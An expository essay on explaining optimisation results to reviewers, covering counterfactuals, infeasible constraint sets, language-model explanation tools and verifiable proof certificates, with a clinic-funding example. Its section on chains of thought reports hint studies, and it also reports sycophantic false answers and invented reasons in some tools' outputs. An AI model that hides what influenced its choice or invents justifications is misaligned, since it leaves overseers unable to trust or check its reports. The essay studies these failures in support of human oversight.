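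A supplier who acts on a weak counterfactual can still sell nothing, as Kurtz and colleagues show with a small version of the World Food Programme's diet problem. The cheapest basket in their example is 1,750 grams of wheat from Supplier 1. Supplier 2 sells nothing, and she asks how far she must cut her prices to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The weak counterfactual is to cut the price of her beans from 1,434 to 150 and of her rice from 1,336 to 75, reductions of about 90 per cent or more. When the researchers solved the problem with these prices, the software still chose only wheat from Supplier 1, because that basket now cost the same as one containing her beans and rice.

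In the relative counterfactual, only the price of her wheat changes, falling from 500 to 29.1. A basket that includes her beans and rice then costs no more than the original basket, but the cheapest basket contains only her wheat. She would sell the beans and rice only if the buyer agreed to include them, so a relative counterfactual is best understood as a starting point for negotiation. The researchers found no strong counterfactual within two hours.

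### A search inside a search

Finding the smallest weak counterfactual for a linear program means solving this problem, in which hats mark the original data:

minimise the distance between (c, A, b) and (ĉ, Â, b̂)

subject to: x solves "minimise cᵀz subject to Az ≥ b and z ≥ 0",

x has the requested feature, and (c, A, b) is a change the modeller allows

The first constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The outer search tries new data, and the inner problem finds the best plan for that data. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. The weak version is optimistic, because it assumes that any tie will be resolved in the asker's favour, and the strong version is pessimistic.

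In linear programs, the strong duality theorem can replace the inner problem with ordinary inequalities. A permitted plan x is optimal exactly when there is a list of shadow prices y ≥ 0 such that Aᵀy ≤ c and cᵀx ≤ bᵀy. No permitted plan can cost less than bᵀy, and x costs exactly that much. But c, x, b and y are all unknown, and the last inequality multiplies c by x and b by y. The set of changes that work can then split into separate pieces, so a solver may find the best change in one piece and miss a smaller one in another.

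Relative counterfactuals avoid the inner problem because they don't require x to be optimal. With a tolerance τ, the conditions are only:

cᵀx ≤ τĉᵀx̂, Ax ≥ b, and x has the requested feature

These conditions still multiply unknown prices by unknown amounts. Kurtz and colleagues avoid this by treating the total spent on each food as a single unknown, w = price × amount, and doing the same for the nutrients it supplies. The conditions then no longer multiply unknowns, and dividing w by the amount at the end gives the price. This method works only if amounts can't be negative, the figures for each food can change independently of those for other foods, and the size of a change is measured in certain ways.

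Relative counterfactuals took much less time to compute than weak ones. In the full diet problem, with five suppliers who could change only their prices, relative counterfactuals took at most 0.2 seconds and weak ones took between 5 and 60 seconds. When suppliers could also change the nutrients in their products, every calculation of a weak counterfactual reached the one-hour limit. Kurtz and colleagues left out strong counterfactuals because numerical errors often made it impossible to confirm that a result was a strong counterfactual. On a standard collection of linear programs with up to about 22,000 variables, relative counterfactuals averaged 11 seconds or less in every size class.

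### Clinics can't come in fractions

The clinic problem is an integer program, so neither strong duality nor the spending trick applies. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, prove that finding weak and strong counterfactuals is a step harder than integer programming itself, even when only one constraint can change. Even checking a proposed counterfactual means solving integer programs, whereas answers to many other hard problems are quick to check.

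To check a weak counterfactual, one solves the changed problem twice, first without requiring North and then with North forced in, as in CMAoE. The change works if the two scores are equal. With the original data the scores are 90 and 86, so the data must change for North to be in a best plan. With a budget of 11, both scores are 104, from North and South. A strong counterfactual needs a third calculation, to confirm that the best plan without North scores less. Here that plan is East and South, which scores 90, so the change passes this test too.

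When only constraints can change, the algorithm works through possible scores one at a time. Suppose the four building costs can change in whole units, and the target is North and East with 86 people. Starting with the original costs, the algorithm uses an ordinary solver to search for an affordable plan that scores more than 86. It finds East and South, so it adds a requirement that together they cost more than 10. The smallest change that meets this requirement is to raise the cost of East or South by one unit. A second search finds nothing better than 86, and the algorithm moves on to other scores. A target of 104 requires North and South to fit the budget, so one of them has to be a unit cheaper.

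Engelhardt and colleagues tested their algorithms on 960 knapsack-type problems with 10 to 40 items, where each weight could change by up to 5 per cent. Within a limit of ten hours per problem, the algorithms found the smallest change in 668 cases and reported in 250 that no permitted change would work. They ran out of time in the other 42, of which 32 had 40 items. By contrast, modern software can easily find the best plan for 40 items.

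Larger problems are manageable if only a limited part can change. For route-planning problems with 45 to 262 locations, the researchers looked for small changes to a single constraint that would remove a given location from the best route. They found weak counterfactuals in 22 of 44 problems, in 15 seconds on average. But exact methods seem far from able to handle a plan on the scale of Ethiopia's, with many disputed inputs, for now.

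*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) describes a program that gains speed by not guaranteeing that it finds the smallest change. The program tries many random changes near the original data and checks whether each one works. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the changes that work from those that don't. Each question is whether a particular plan would be permitted, for instance whether North and South would fit the budget. The program then computes the nearest change in each promising branch and tries to move it closer to the original data.

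The questions take this form because of a theorem. Under mild conditions, if the smallest counterfactual changes a constraint, some plan only just satisfies the changed constraint. Changing North's cost to 4 is an example, since North and South together then cost exactly 10.

On 125 knapsack-type problems where both methods found an answer, the tree took a median of 21 seconds and the exact method 989. The median size of the change was 37 for the tree and 36 for the exact method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Goerigk and colleagues' method could also use fractional changes. They also seem to have reused the running times from the earlier paper, so faster hardware may explain part of the gap. They tested another 100 questions about which facilities to open or close, with 50 customers and up to 50 possible sites, and found counterfactuals for 82 of them. No exact method could solve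 these, so nobody knows how close the counterfactuals are to the smallest possible change.

The tree method cannot prove that no counterfactual exists. In 13 of the knapsack-type problems, it found no counterfactual although the exact method found one. A ministry using the tree method could truthfully tell North that it had found no change that would have helped, but it could not rule out that such a change existed.

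### Several true answers for North

Even with unlimited computing power, the ministry would have to choose what to tell North, because many different changes would put North into the plan. These are some of them, with costs in whole units:

| Change to the inputs | New best plan | District that loses its clinic | Who would have to answer a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| North reaches more than 54 people, not 50 | North and East | South | Whoever estimated the population |
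| North's clinic costs 4, not 5 | North and South | East | North's own planners |
| The budget is 11, not 10 | North and South | East | The finance ministry |
| East's clinic costs 5, not 4 | North and East | South | Whoever estimated East's costs |
| Each person in North counts for more than 1.08 | North and East | South | Whoever set the objective |

Every row is true, and a letter to North could cite any one of them without misrepresenting the model. But if the letter mentions only population, the official in North will probably dispute the census. If it mentions only her clinic's cost, she will look for savings, and may blame her own staff. If it mentions the budget, she has a reason to write to the finance minister, perhaps with her colleagues in the other districts. Whoever picks the row strongly influences what she complains about and to whom.

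Asking for the smallest change doesn't remove this influence, because somebody has to decide how to measure size. In percentages, the population figure needs the smallest change, since an 8 per cent increase is enough for a tie. The budget would have to rise by 10 per cent, and North's cost would have to fall by 20 per cent. In raw numbers, one unit of money looks smaller than four people. The clinic problem doesn't include an exchange rate between people and money, so the modeller has to invent one.

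The ministry also decides which inputs may change. If it treats the budget as fixed, the software will never identify the budget as the obstacle, even if a small increase would have been enough. Sometimes the choice of method unintentionally restricts which inputs can change. Kurtz and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Anton Korikov, Alexander Shleyfman and Chris Beck with introducing counterfactuals for optimisation. That paper's method could change only the figures in the objective function. Applied to the clinics, it could suggest that North needed more people, or that its people needed to count for more, but not that the ministry needed more money.

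When two changes are equally small, the order of the search can determine which one the explanation gives. Engelhardt and colleagues' algorithm for constraints keeps the first change it finds unless a later one is smaller. In the clinic example, a cheaper clinic in North and a more expensive one in East are both changes of one unit, so the explanation given to North could cite either.

If costs can be fractions, there may also be no smallest change that alters the result. If East's clinic cost 4.01, East and South would be over budget, and North and East would win. An increase of 0.005 would have the same effect, and so would half of that, and so on. Kurtz and colleagues recommend adding another kind of explanation, based on considerations outside the model, when the smallest change is tiny or zero. They also suggest using counterfactuals together with "what-if" comparisons of the kind CMAoE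 makes, which are usually much easier to compute. That seems sensible, because several counterfactuals and one contrastive explanation would still fit on a page, and a ministry that sent all of them would find it harder to influence what the complaint is about.

### Advice that nobody can follow

Some counterfactuals require changes that the person asking can't make. When Zehtabi and colleagues compared CMAoE with a counterfactual method, they left out vehicle routing because the counterfactuals would have involved changing the distances between places. The official in North can't easily add people to her district either, although she might run a minibus from villages too far away to walk from.

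The smallest change that would get a rejected option chosen is often a change to other options' figures. In an example from Engelhardt and colleagues, the task is to find the cheapest set of items, out of ten, that weighs at least 2,358. The best set has three items and weighs 2,401. For four of the seven rejected items, the smallest such change takes a total of 44 off the weights of the chosen three, leaving them one short of the requirement. In five of the seven cases, the rejected item's own figures stay the same. A district in that position would learn that it could have had a clinic if its neighbours' proposals had been worse, which is accurate but doesn't show it anything to improve in its own proposal.

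One remedy is to allow changes only to things the person asking controls, and Kurtz and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could set these limits themselves. North controls only the cost of its clinic, so the advice would be to reduce it to 4. This is useful if the official wants to do better next year, but if she wants to challenge this year's decision, it leaves out the inputs she has most reason to question, such as the budget and the weights, because other people control them. It also implies that North missed out because it planned to spend too much, when a budget of 11 would have had the same effect as the lower cost.

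Advice that North can follow may still fail, because a counterfactual holds everything else constant. Suppose West also asks, and learns that it would get a clinic if it reached more than 36 people. West sets up a minibus and reaches 37, so South and West would win with 91 people if nothing else changed. Meanwhile, North cuts its cost to 4. North and South now fit the budget and reach 104 people, so West has paid for a minibus and still has no clinic. Both districts received correct answers, but each answer was calculated with the other district's proposal unchanged.

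The official who signs the plan wants to know whether to trust the recommendation, so a counterfactual can help her even if it describes a change nobody can make. The most useful one may be that North and East become the best plan if South reaches fewer than 50 people, though nobody in North would think to ask for it. If the three months of floods on the road to South mean a quarter fewer people, South reaches about 40, and the recommendation is wrong.

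## Explanations put into words by language models

To get these answers, the official in North needs somebody, usually a specialist, to turn her question into a constraint, run the solver again and explain the output. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, report that a single what-if question about Microsoft's server deliveries used to occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

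People have wanted to automate this work since at least 1983. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) quotes a paper from that year in which Greenberg hoped that people would one day question optimisation models in ordinary language. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have made this practical.

A language model can put a solver's result into words, but it can also add a reason that didn't come from the solver. "With North, the best plan reaches 86 people, not 90" states such a result. "North missed out because its roads are poor" sounds just as reasonable, but the clinic program contains nothing about roads. Someone who reads only the text can't tell which sentence is based on the solver's result.

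### From a question to a set of conflicting constraints

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) proposes LLMxMIP, a method in which the solver finds the reasons and the language model only puts them into words. In one example, software plans a computing degree at Western Sydney University, spreading subjects over six semesters so that the student's skills come as close as possible to those her preferred job requires. One plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4.

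LLMxMIP turns the question into a constraint, "Programming Fundamentals is in semester 4", and adds it to the rules of the degree. It also requires the new plan to score at least as well as the recommended one. The software then checks whether any plan meets all these conditions.

If none does, the solver looks for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. *Why Not?* (2026), which uses such sets in mission planning, describes a simple way to find one. The software removes each constraint in turn and tests whether the rest still conflict. If they do, the constraint wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out; otherwise, the software puts it back.

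The set for the student's question contains the question itself and eight rules. Programming Fundamentals must come before Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, which run only in spring. The student needs one of those two before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn. Semester 4 is a spring semester, so if she took Programming Fundamentals then, she could not take the next subject until semester 6 or Operating Systems Programming until semester 7, and there is no semester 7. The eighth rule is that she can't take Programming Fundamentals twice.

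The software arranges these constraints in a "graph of reasons", which links any two constraints that share a decision variable. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, had already built such graphs without a language model. The graph of an irreducible set is always connected. If it had two parts with no shared variables, a plan could satisfy each part separately, and therefore both together, so there would be no conflict.

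A template written in advance by an expert turns each constraint into a sentence. The language model then writes a paragraph from these sentences, the links between them, the question and part of the plan.

The language model's paragraph in the paper covers all eight rules, and Lera-Leri and colleagues call it free of mistakes. But it implies that both spring subjects are necessary before Operating Systems Programming, when the rule requires only one. The recommended plan doesn't include Object Oriented Programming. The solver used the correct rule, so the error came from the language model.

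The method is more useful when the student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 3. The solver finds no conflict, because a plan that puts it there is just as good, and LLMxMIP can tell her so. When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model only the plan and the data, it answered falsely that moving the subject to semester 3 would break the prerequisites of other subjects. The student's question implies that there is a reason, and they blame the false answer on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to believe.

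### Why not North?

In the clinic example, "why not North?" gives the software three conditions to meet at once:

N = 1 (the question)

5N + 4E + 6S + 3W ≤ 10 (the budget)

50N + 36E + 54S + 24W ≥ 90 (a score as good as the recommended plan's)

No plan meets all three conditions, since the best affordable plan with North reaches only 86 people. Any two can be met together. East and South reach at least 90 people within the budget, North and South reach 104 people but exceed the budget, and North and East are affordable but reach fewer than 90. The conflicting set therefore contains all three conditions, and a language model could accurately write, "No plan that includes North and costs at most 10 reaches 90 people."

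Other questions produce different sets:

| Question | Conflicting set | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|
| Why not both North and South? | The question and the budget | The pair is unaffordable, however many people it reaches |
| Why not North? | The question, the budget and the target of 90 | North is affordable, but only in a plan that reaches fewer people |
| Why not North, if it reached 54 people? | None | A plan with North is as good as the recommended one |

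The method can therefore explain why the ministry didn't fund both North and South, which CMAoE could not do. But LLMxMIP never looks for the best plan that includes North, so the official doesn't learn that that plan reaches 86 people. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave such figures out on purpose because, following Miller's survey, they think numerical comparisons don't belong in explanations. Leaving them out may suit a student, but an official considering an override needs to know whether it would mean reaching 4 fewer people or 40.

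The set also leaves out the condition that clinics can't be divided, which the conflict depends on. The North clinic and five-sixths of the South clinic would together cost exactly 10 and reach 95 people. Lera-Leri and colleagues' definition treats the values a variable may take as part of the variable, not as a constraint, so the reasons would not include this condition.

A question can have several conflicting sets, and the solver usually returns only one. Suppose North and South also share a construction team that can build one clinic a year. If the official asks "why not both?", building both conflicts with the budget and, separately, with the limit on the team. If the explanation includes only the team's limit, she may spend weeks finding a second team before she learns that the budget couldn't cover both clinics anyway. Shorter sets are easier to read, but finding the smallest one can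 take a lot of computation. CPLEX, the solver in these experiments, doesn't guarantee the smallest set, though Lera-Leri and colleagues say it usually finds one.

### What the evaluation measured

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested LLMxMIP on degree planning and on a standard project-scheduling problem, in which activities compete for resources and the aim is to finish as early as possible. For each of 130 questions, apparently 65 from each domain, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one explanation from the full graph of reasons and another from the same reasons without the links between them.

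| Average per explanation | Degree planning, with links | Degree planning, without links | Project scheduling, with links | Project scheduling, without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Length in words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of schooling needed to follow the text | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The links helped most when there were more than five reasons. With fewer than five, GPT-4o managed without them.

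GPT-4o received the solver's conflicting set both times, so the comparison shows only the value of the links. Apart from the single example about semester 3, the paper doesn't compare either version with a language model that has no solver. According to the abstract, the graph reduces errors, but the paper doesn't count them. Its measure of completeness records whether a text mentions a reason, so an explanation that turns "or" into "and" can still get full marks. The schooling figures come from the Gunning fog index, a standard formula based on the length of sentences and words. The degree plans are for bachelor's students, who have several years less schooling than the figure of nearly 21 years.

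Computing the reasons was fast. Lera-Leri and colleagues timed it on 5,900 questions about degree plans for 118 jobs, where both the plan and the conflicting set typically took about a hundredth of a second. In 1,440 scheduling problems, the median was 3.3 seconds for a conflicting set and 31.2 seconds for the schedule. These times don't include writing the text, which probably takes longer than everything else in degree planning. Questions about why a degree plan leaves out a subject altogether, which are the same kind as "why not North?", took much longer than the other questions about degrees, and the researchers haven't yet established why.

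Nobody outside the research team judged the explanations, and nobody used them to look for a fault in a plan. Lera-Leri and colleagues present their work as a contribution to human oversight. They plan a study in which students will rate the explanations for satisfaction, usefulness and completeness, but good ratings wouldn't show that students can spot a bad plan.

### When the language model also translates the question

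In these experiments, templates turned the questions into constraints, so misunderstood questions were not a problem. Conversational tools let people ask whatever they like, and a language model has to interpret the question.

OptiGuide, a tool that Li, Mellou and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a language model to write code that changes the optimisation model to fit a user's question, and then to put the solver's output into words. On five kinds of planning problem, GPT-4 was correct about 93 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples of the same type of question. With examples of other types only, its best result was 84 per cent, and with no examples its accuracy was 59 per cent. Microsoft's planners and engineers liked the tool, but Li and colleagues call this feedback preliminary and do not report whether anyone made better decisions with it.

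They also saw the language model write code that ran without errors but was completely wrong. Suppose the official asks about North and the code sets W = 1 instead of N = 1. The solver correctly finds that the best plan with West reaches 78 people, and the language model writes that funding North would mean reaching 12 fewer people. The true figure is 4. Every later step worked properly, and the sentence reads as well as a correct one would.

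*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) limits the opportunities for such mistakes by providing fixed functions for common tasks, so the language model usually only has to choose the right function and fill in the details. Twenty-nine graduate students and postdoctoral researchers drafted the questions and answers for a test of 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. The best language model, OpenAI's o3, got 89 per cent right. Without the functions, it got none of the sensitivity questions right, which ask how the best score would respond to small changes in the data.

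"Why not" questions vary too much for fixed functions to handle, so the language model writes the constraint itself. The four language models tested got between 54 and 78 per cent of these questions right. Most of o3's mistakes across all question types were errors of logic, in which the constraint didn't express the question or the software picked a part of the optimisation model that existed but wasn't the one the user meant. All four language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, knowing that most answers are right doesn't help a user recognise a wrong one.

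A language model can also add an invented reason when it puts a correct result into words. Chen and colleagues use one sample conversation to show how to reassure managers who doubt a plan. In it, a manager asks why the plan has two recovery centres, which handle returned products, when one would be cheaper. The solver finds that no permitted plan has only one. OptiChat reports this, then adds that a single centre might lack capacity and cause bottlenecks. That may be true, but the solver's result doesn't show which constraints conflict, and the conversation shows no sign that anyone checked. An irreducible conflicting set would have shown whether capacity was the reason.

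In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that tools like OptiGuide merely summarise results, and propose a system called Explainable Operations Research that gives fuller explanations. In their example, an airline asks what would happen if it used at most 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. The solver finds that the cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The system's explanation reports this correctly. It also rates the impact at about 8 out of 10 and suggests that maintenance or cost concerns may be behind the limits, though the airline had mentioned neither.

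The system also counts how many elements of the mathematical model the question changed, and its text presents this count as proof of a substantial impact. The count is a poor measure of impact. Cutting the cost of North's clinic from 5 to 4 changes one number and gives East's clinic to North, while a long list of new rules might leave the plan unchanged.

The system got the right result on up to 95 per cent of 300 questions, compared with at most 75 per cent for OptiGuide. Experts who didn't know which system had written each explanation gave the new system's explanations an average of more than 9 out of 10. But Zhang and colleagues had first removed every case with a wrong result, because they reasoned that explaining a failure offers no insight. Those cases matter most for oversight, because a reviewer needs to know whether explanations of wrong results look different from explanations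 of right ones.

### When a language model proposes the plan

Some systems give the language model a larger part in the decision. For example, it may write the optimisation model that the solver uses to find the best plan. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *COOPA* that existing systems of this kind have low accuracy on complex problems and produce opaque outputs. If the language model enters a budget of 11, which is more than the ministry has, the solver will correctly report that North and South are optimal for that budget.

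A language model can also do the analysis. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) had a model list the factors that matter in a logistics decision and judge how they affect one another, while ordinary software did the later calculations. People can inspect every step. Over 100 runs, the model's factors matched those in a human analysis by only 55.5 per cent on average, yet a second language model graded the work about as highly as the human version. A different list may not be worse, but a reviewer can't tell from the grade that the lists differ.

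The official could instead describe the four districts to a chatbot and ask which to fund. Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning does not always show how the model reached its choice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

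Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they often test faithfulness by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) sets out one version. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning admits it:

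faithfulness score = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 41,832 runs. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. In earlier tests, it was 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

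The official may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. These percentages apparently come from an earlier keyword count.

None of these percentages is very precise, because the score depends on what is counted as an acknowledgement, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates. The hint tests also use questions with known answers, not public plans, so they don't measure how often a language model would misreport its reasons for choosing a clinic. They do show that a model can be influenced by one thing and give other reasons. Suppose the ministry's file includes a note that the minister is fond of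 North. A language model might recommend North and East because of this, but explain that the plan leaves a unit of money in reserve. That explanation would be misleading in the same way as the ministry's announcement about the reserve, though possibly nobody would have intended to mislead.

Fluent text can't make up for this, because it comes from the same process as the recommendation. If the language model misread South's cost as 7, it will probably write a clear explanation that East and South are over budget. With LLMxMIP, by contrast, the solver has ruled out every affordable plan that includes North and reaches 90 people. How well the explanation is written doesn't affect the certainty of that result.

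Good wording still matters, since an official who can't read solver output would otherwise have nothing to examine. But she can check only claims that she can compare with something outside the text. She can add up the figures herself if she reads that North and East cost 9 and reach 86 people, but if she reads that a plan would cause "operational bottlenecks", she would have to ask which constraint that means.

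## What a reviewer can check

An official who signs off on "East and South, 90 people, optimal" accepts four claims: that the plan obeys the constraints, that no permitted plan scores better, that the data and constraints match the world, and that the objective is right. Each claim needs a different check, often by a different person.

| What to check | In the clinic example | Who could do it | What it takes |
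|---|---|---|---|
| The plan obeys the constraints | East and South cost 4 + 6 = 10 | Anyone with the plan and the constraints | Simple arithmetic, or a short program for a large plan |
| No permitted plan scores better | No affordable plan reaches more than 90 people | A checking program, if the solver supplies a proof | Extra computing time, from seconds to hours |
| The data and constraints match the world | A clinic in South would reach 54 people | District staff, surveyors, engineers | Days or months of visits and counting |
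| The objective is right | The ministry should maximise the number of people reached | Ministers and the public they answer to | Argument, which no calculation can settle |

The first check is easy because people can test a plan directly. To check whether a plan respects each district's quota, an auditor needs only the plan and the quotas. In *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), confirming that a circuit designed by software worked took 17.5 millionths of a second. The check is still worth making, as *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) reports that leading solvers sometimes return "solutions" that break the constraints, or wrongly claim that a solution is optimal.

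The second check, whether a better plan exists, is harder. If someone finds a better plan, the official can add up its figures, but no example can show her that none exists. Pandey's circuits present the same problem. Since 2001, researchers have cut the best known circuit for one widely studied encryption step from 108 gates to 88, and anyone can test the smaller circuit. But the only known lower limit is 32, from a simple count, so nobody can tell whether 88 is close to the minimum.

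### A price that limits every plan

The official can list every affordable pair when there are four districts, but not when there are thirty sites. In that case she can use a certificate, extra information that lets someone confirm a result without repeating the search.

The simplest certificate for the clinics is a single number, the budget's shadow price of 9 people per unit of money. North reaches 50 people and its 5 units are worth 45 at this price, which leaves 5 over. East and South come out exactly even, and West falls 3 short. For every possible plan, therefore:

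people reached = 9 × money spent + 5N − 3W

The ministry can spend at most 10, the second term is at most 5, and the third can only reduce the total. So no affordable plan reaches more than 90 + 5 = 95 people.

The official doesn't need to know how the price of 9 was chosen. A price of 8 or 10 would give a limit of 100, which is also true but less useful. Even a badly chosen price gives a true limit, so she doesn't have to trust whoever chose it.

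A limit can also help with plans that nobody claims are optimal, such as those from Ethiopia's greedy method or Boston's local search. North and East reach 86 people, just over 90 per cent of the limit of 95. The official therefore knows that this plan achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible score, even if nobody has found the best plan.

If the ministry could build five-sixths of the clinic in South, a plan would reach this limit exactly, as strong duality guarantees. With whole clinics, there is a gap between the limit of 95 and the plan's 90. To close it, the proof considers plans without North and plans with North separately:

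| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without North, no plan reaches more than 90 | N = 0 in the formula above |
| 2 | With North, South gets nothing | 5 units remain and South costs 6 |
| 3 | With North, at most one of East and West gets a clinic | Together they cost 7 |
| 4 | With North, no plan reaches more than 86 | 50 people in North and at most 36 elsewhere |
| 5 | No plan reaches more than 90 | Every plan either includes North or doesn't |

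East and South reach 90, so they are optimal.

Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) designed a file format for such proofs, called VIPR, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) lists the three kinds of step it allows: adding up multiples of constraints, as in step 1; rounding, because a limit of five-sixths of a clinic means no clinic can open; and splitting into cases. A solver's search forms a tree of cases within cases. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes how a VIPR file records that search as a flat list, with the assumptions behind each line.

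### Proofs too long to read

The clinic proof needs only one split. In a larger problem, each case may need splitting in two again, and twenty rounds produce about a million cases. Cheung and colleagues point out that a short proof may not exist for some integer programs.

The length of a proof also depends on which steps it can use. Suppose 41 districts each want a clinic that costs 2, and the budget is 41. The ministry can fund at most 20 clinics, and a proof can show this in one line by halving the budget constraint and rounding 20½ down to 20. A proof that only splits on one district at a time and applies prices to each case would need more than two million cases, because the price limit stays at 20½ clinics until the proof has fixed the decision for at least 21 districts.

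Cheung and colleagues tested VIPR on 107 problems, with limits of one hour and 10 gigabytes per problem. Of the 57 easier problems, their solver solved 54 when it wrote no certificates and 39 when it did, partly because only some of its methods could produce certificates. Those 39 certificates averaged 34 megabytes after a program had removed redundant lines, enough to fill more than 10,000 printed pages. A computer needed about 12 seconds on average to check one, compared with 48 seconds to solve the problem and write the certificate.

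Checking a proof can take longer than solving the problem. Pandey produced 111 proofs that no smaller circuit existed, and checking them took 1.9 times as long as solving. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check. All 111 passed. Pandey notes that previously nobody could have ruled out that errors in the solver had corrupted some of the results.

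Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, write that certificates of optimality are typically as hard to understand as the solutions and "cannot be called an explanation". That seems right, but a certificate can still reduce how much the official has to take on trust. Without one, she relies on a solver that may have several hundred thousand lines of code. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts* considers it unrealistic to prove such software correct, and recommends certifying each result instead. In proof logging, the solver records a proof as it works, and a much simpler program checks every line. An auditor can run this checker without access to the supplier's software.

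VeriPB is a proof format for problems with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints, such as the clinic program. According to *PBLean* (2026), it can record steps that older formats cannot express efficiently, including arithmetic on whole constraints like the halving above. CakePB, a checker for these proofs, has itself been formally proved correct. The PBLean software does a similar job inside Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, and runs its checker as compiled code. Pandey warns that this requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small core. The official still has to trust much less than an entire solver.

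Public agencies could ask suppliers for certificates. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest between solvers, already has a track that requires VeriPB certificates of optimality. But there are practical obstacles. The checker Pandey used rejected proofs from the default solver, so Pandey had to switch to another solver. Four proofs also seemed impossible to check until Pandey removed a time limit.

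### A correct proof about the wrong number

Suppose a surveyor finds that a clinic in South would reach 48 people, not 54. East and South would then reach 84 people, so North and East would be better, with 86. Everything in the official's file would still be correct for the figure the modeller entered. The certificate would prove that no affordable plan scores more than 90, and the contrastive explanation would give a loss of 4 people for including North, when the ministry would really gain 2. A checker can't detect this error because it compares the proof only with the numbers in the program.

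In Pandey's work, the software built the wrong table of numbers for an encryption method called CLEFIA. No internal check could have caught the mistake, because a circuit can match the wrong table perfectly. Pandey found it because a standard method gave a circuit of 134 gates, while other researchers had reported 121.

Some verifiers, such as the one in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), also confirm that the constraints correctly encode the original description of the task. A similar check for the clinics could catch the mistake if a modeller typed 54 when the ministry's file gave 48. To find an error in the file itself, somebody would have to go to South.

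The official can't verify every figure, but a computer can tell her which ones matter most. East and South stay optimal as long as each of these figures, taken alone, remains within its limit:

| District | People reached in the model | Limit | Error it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 54 | At least 50 | 7 per cent too high |
| North | 50 | At most 54 | 8 per cent too low |
| East | 36 | At least 24 | 33 per cent too high |
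| West | 24 | At most 36 | 50 per cent too low |

The last column gives the change needed as a share of the model's figure. If the reviewer has only one afternoon, she should spend it on South and North. *pyoptexplain* (2026) presents a software library for this kind of work, which includes an analysis of how changes in the data affect an optimal solution.

The limits in the table assume that only one figure is wrong. If South would reach 52 people and North 53, both figures are within their limits, but North and East together would reach 89 people, while East and South would reach only 88.

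Robust optimisation deals with uncertain data in advance by looking for a plan that does well across a range of possible figures. If South might reach anywhere from 48 to 54 people, East and South together could reach as few as 84, while North and East would reach 86 regardless. A cautious ministry might therefore choose North and East, although they would reach 4 fewer people than East and South if South did reach 54.

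None of these methods would reveal a constraint that nobody entered. If the ministry can find enough midwives for only one of East and South, the plan won't work, but no calculation on the clinic program will show it. The official has to hear it from someone who knows how many midwives there are.

### Rules that people can apply themselves

The official could ask for a rule she can apply herself, since she can't read a proof. One such rule is to fund districts in order of value for money. This selects North and East, and reaches 4.4 per cent fewer people than the optimum. But a clerk in any of the four districts can repeat the calculation, and a resident can see what the ministry is trying to achieve and object to it.

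The loss can be much larger with other numbers. Suppose one district wants a clinic that costs 1 and reaches 11 people, and another wants a hospital that costs 10 and reaches 100. The rule funds the clinic first, which leaves too little for the hospital, so the ministry reaches 11 people when it could have reached 100. An agency should measure this loss on its own decisions before relying on a simple rule.

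*A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) uses optimisation to find a good rule. The method is meant for organisations that solve similar problems repeatedly. It selects a few plans in advance and a short series of yes-or-no questions that determines which plan to use. Suppose the ministry's budget is 9, 10 or 11, depending on the year. The rule might be to fund North and South if the budget is 11, and North and East otherwise. This gives the best plan when the budget is 9 or 11, and falls 4 people short of the best plan when it is 10.

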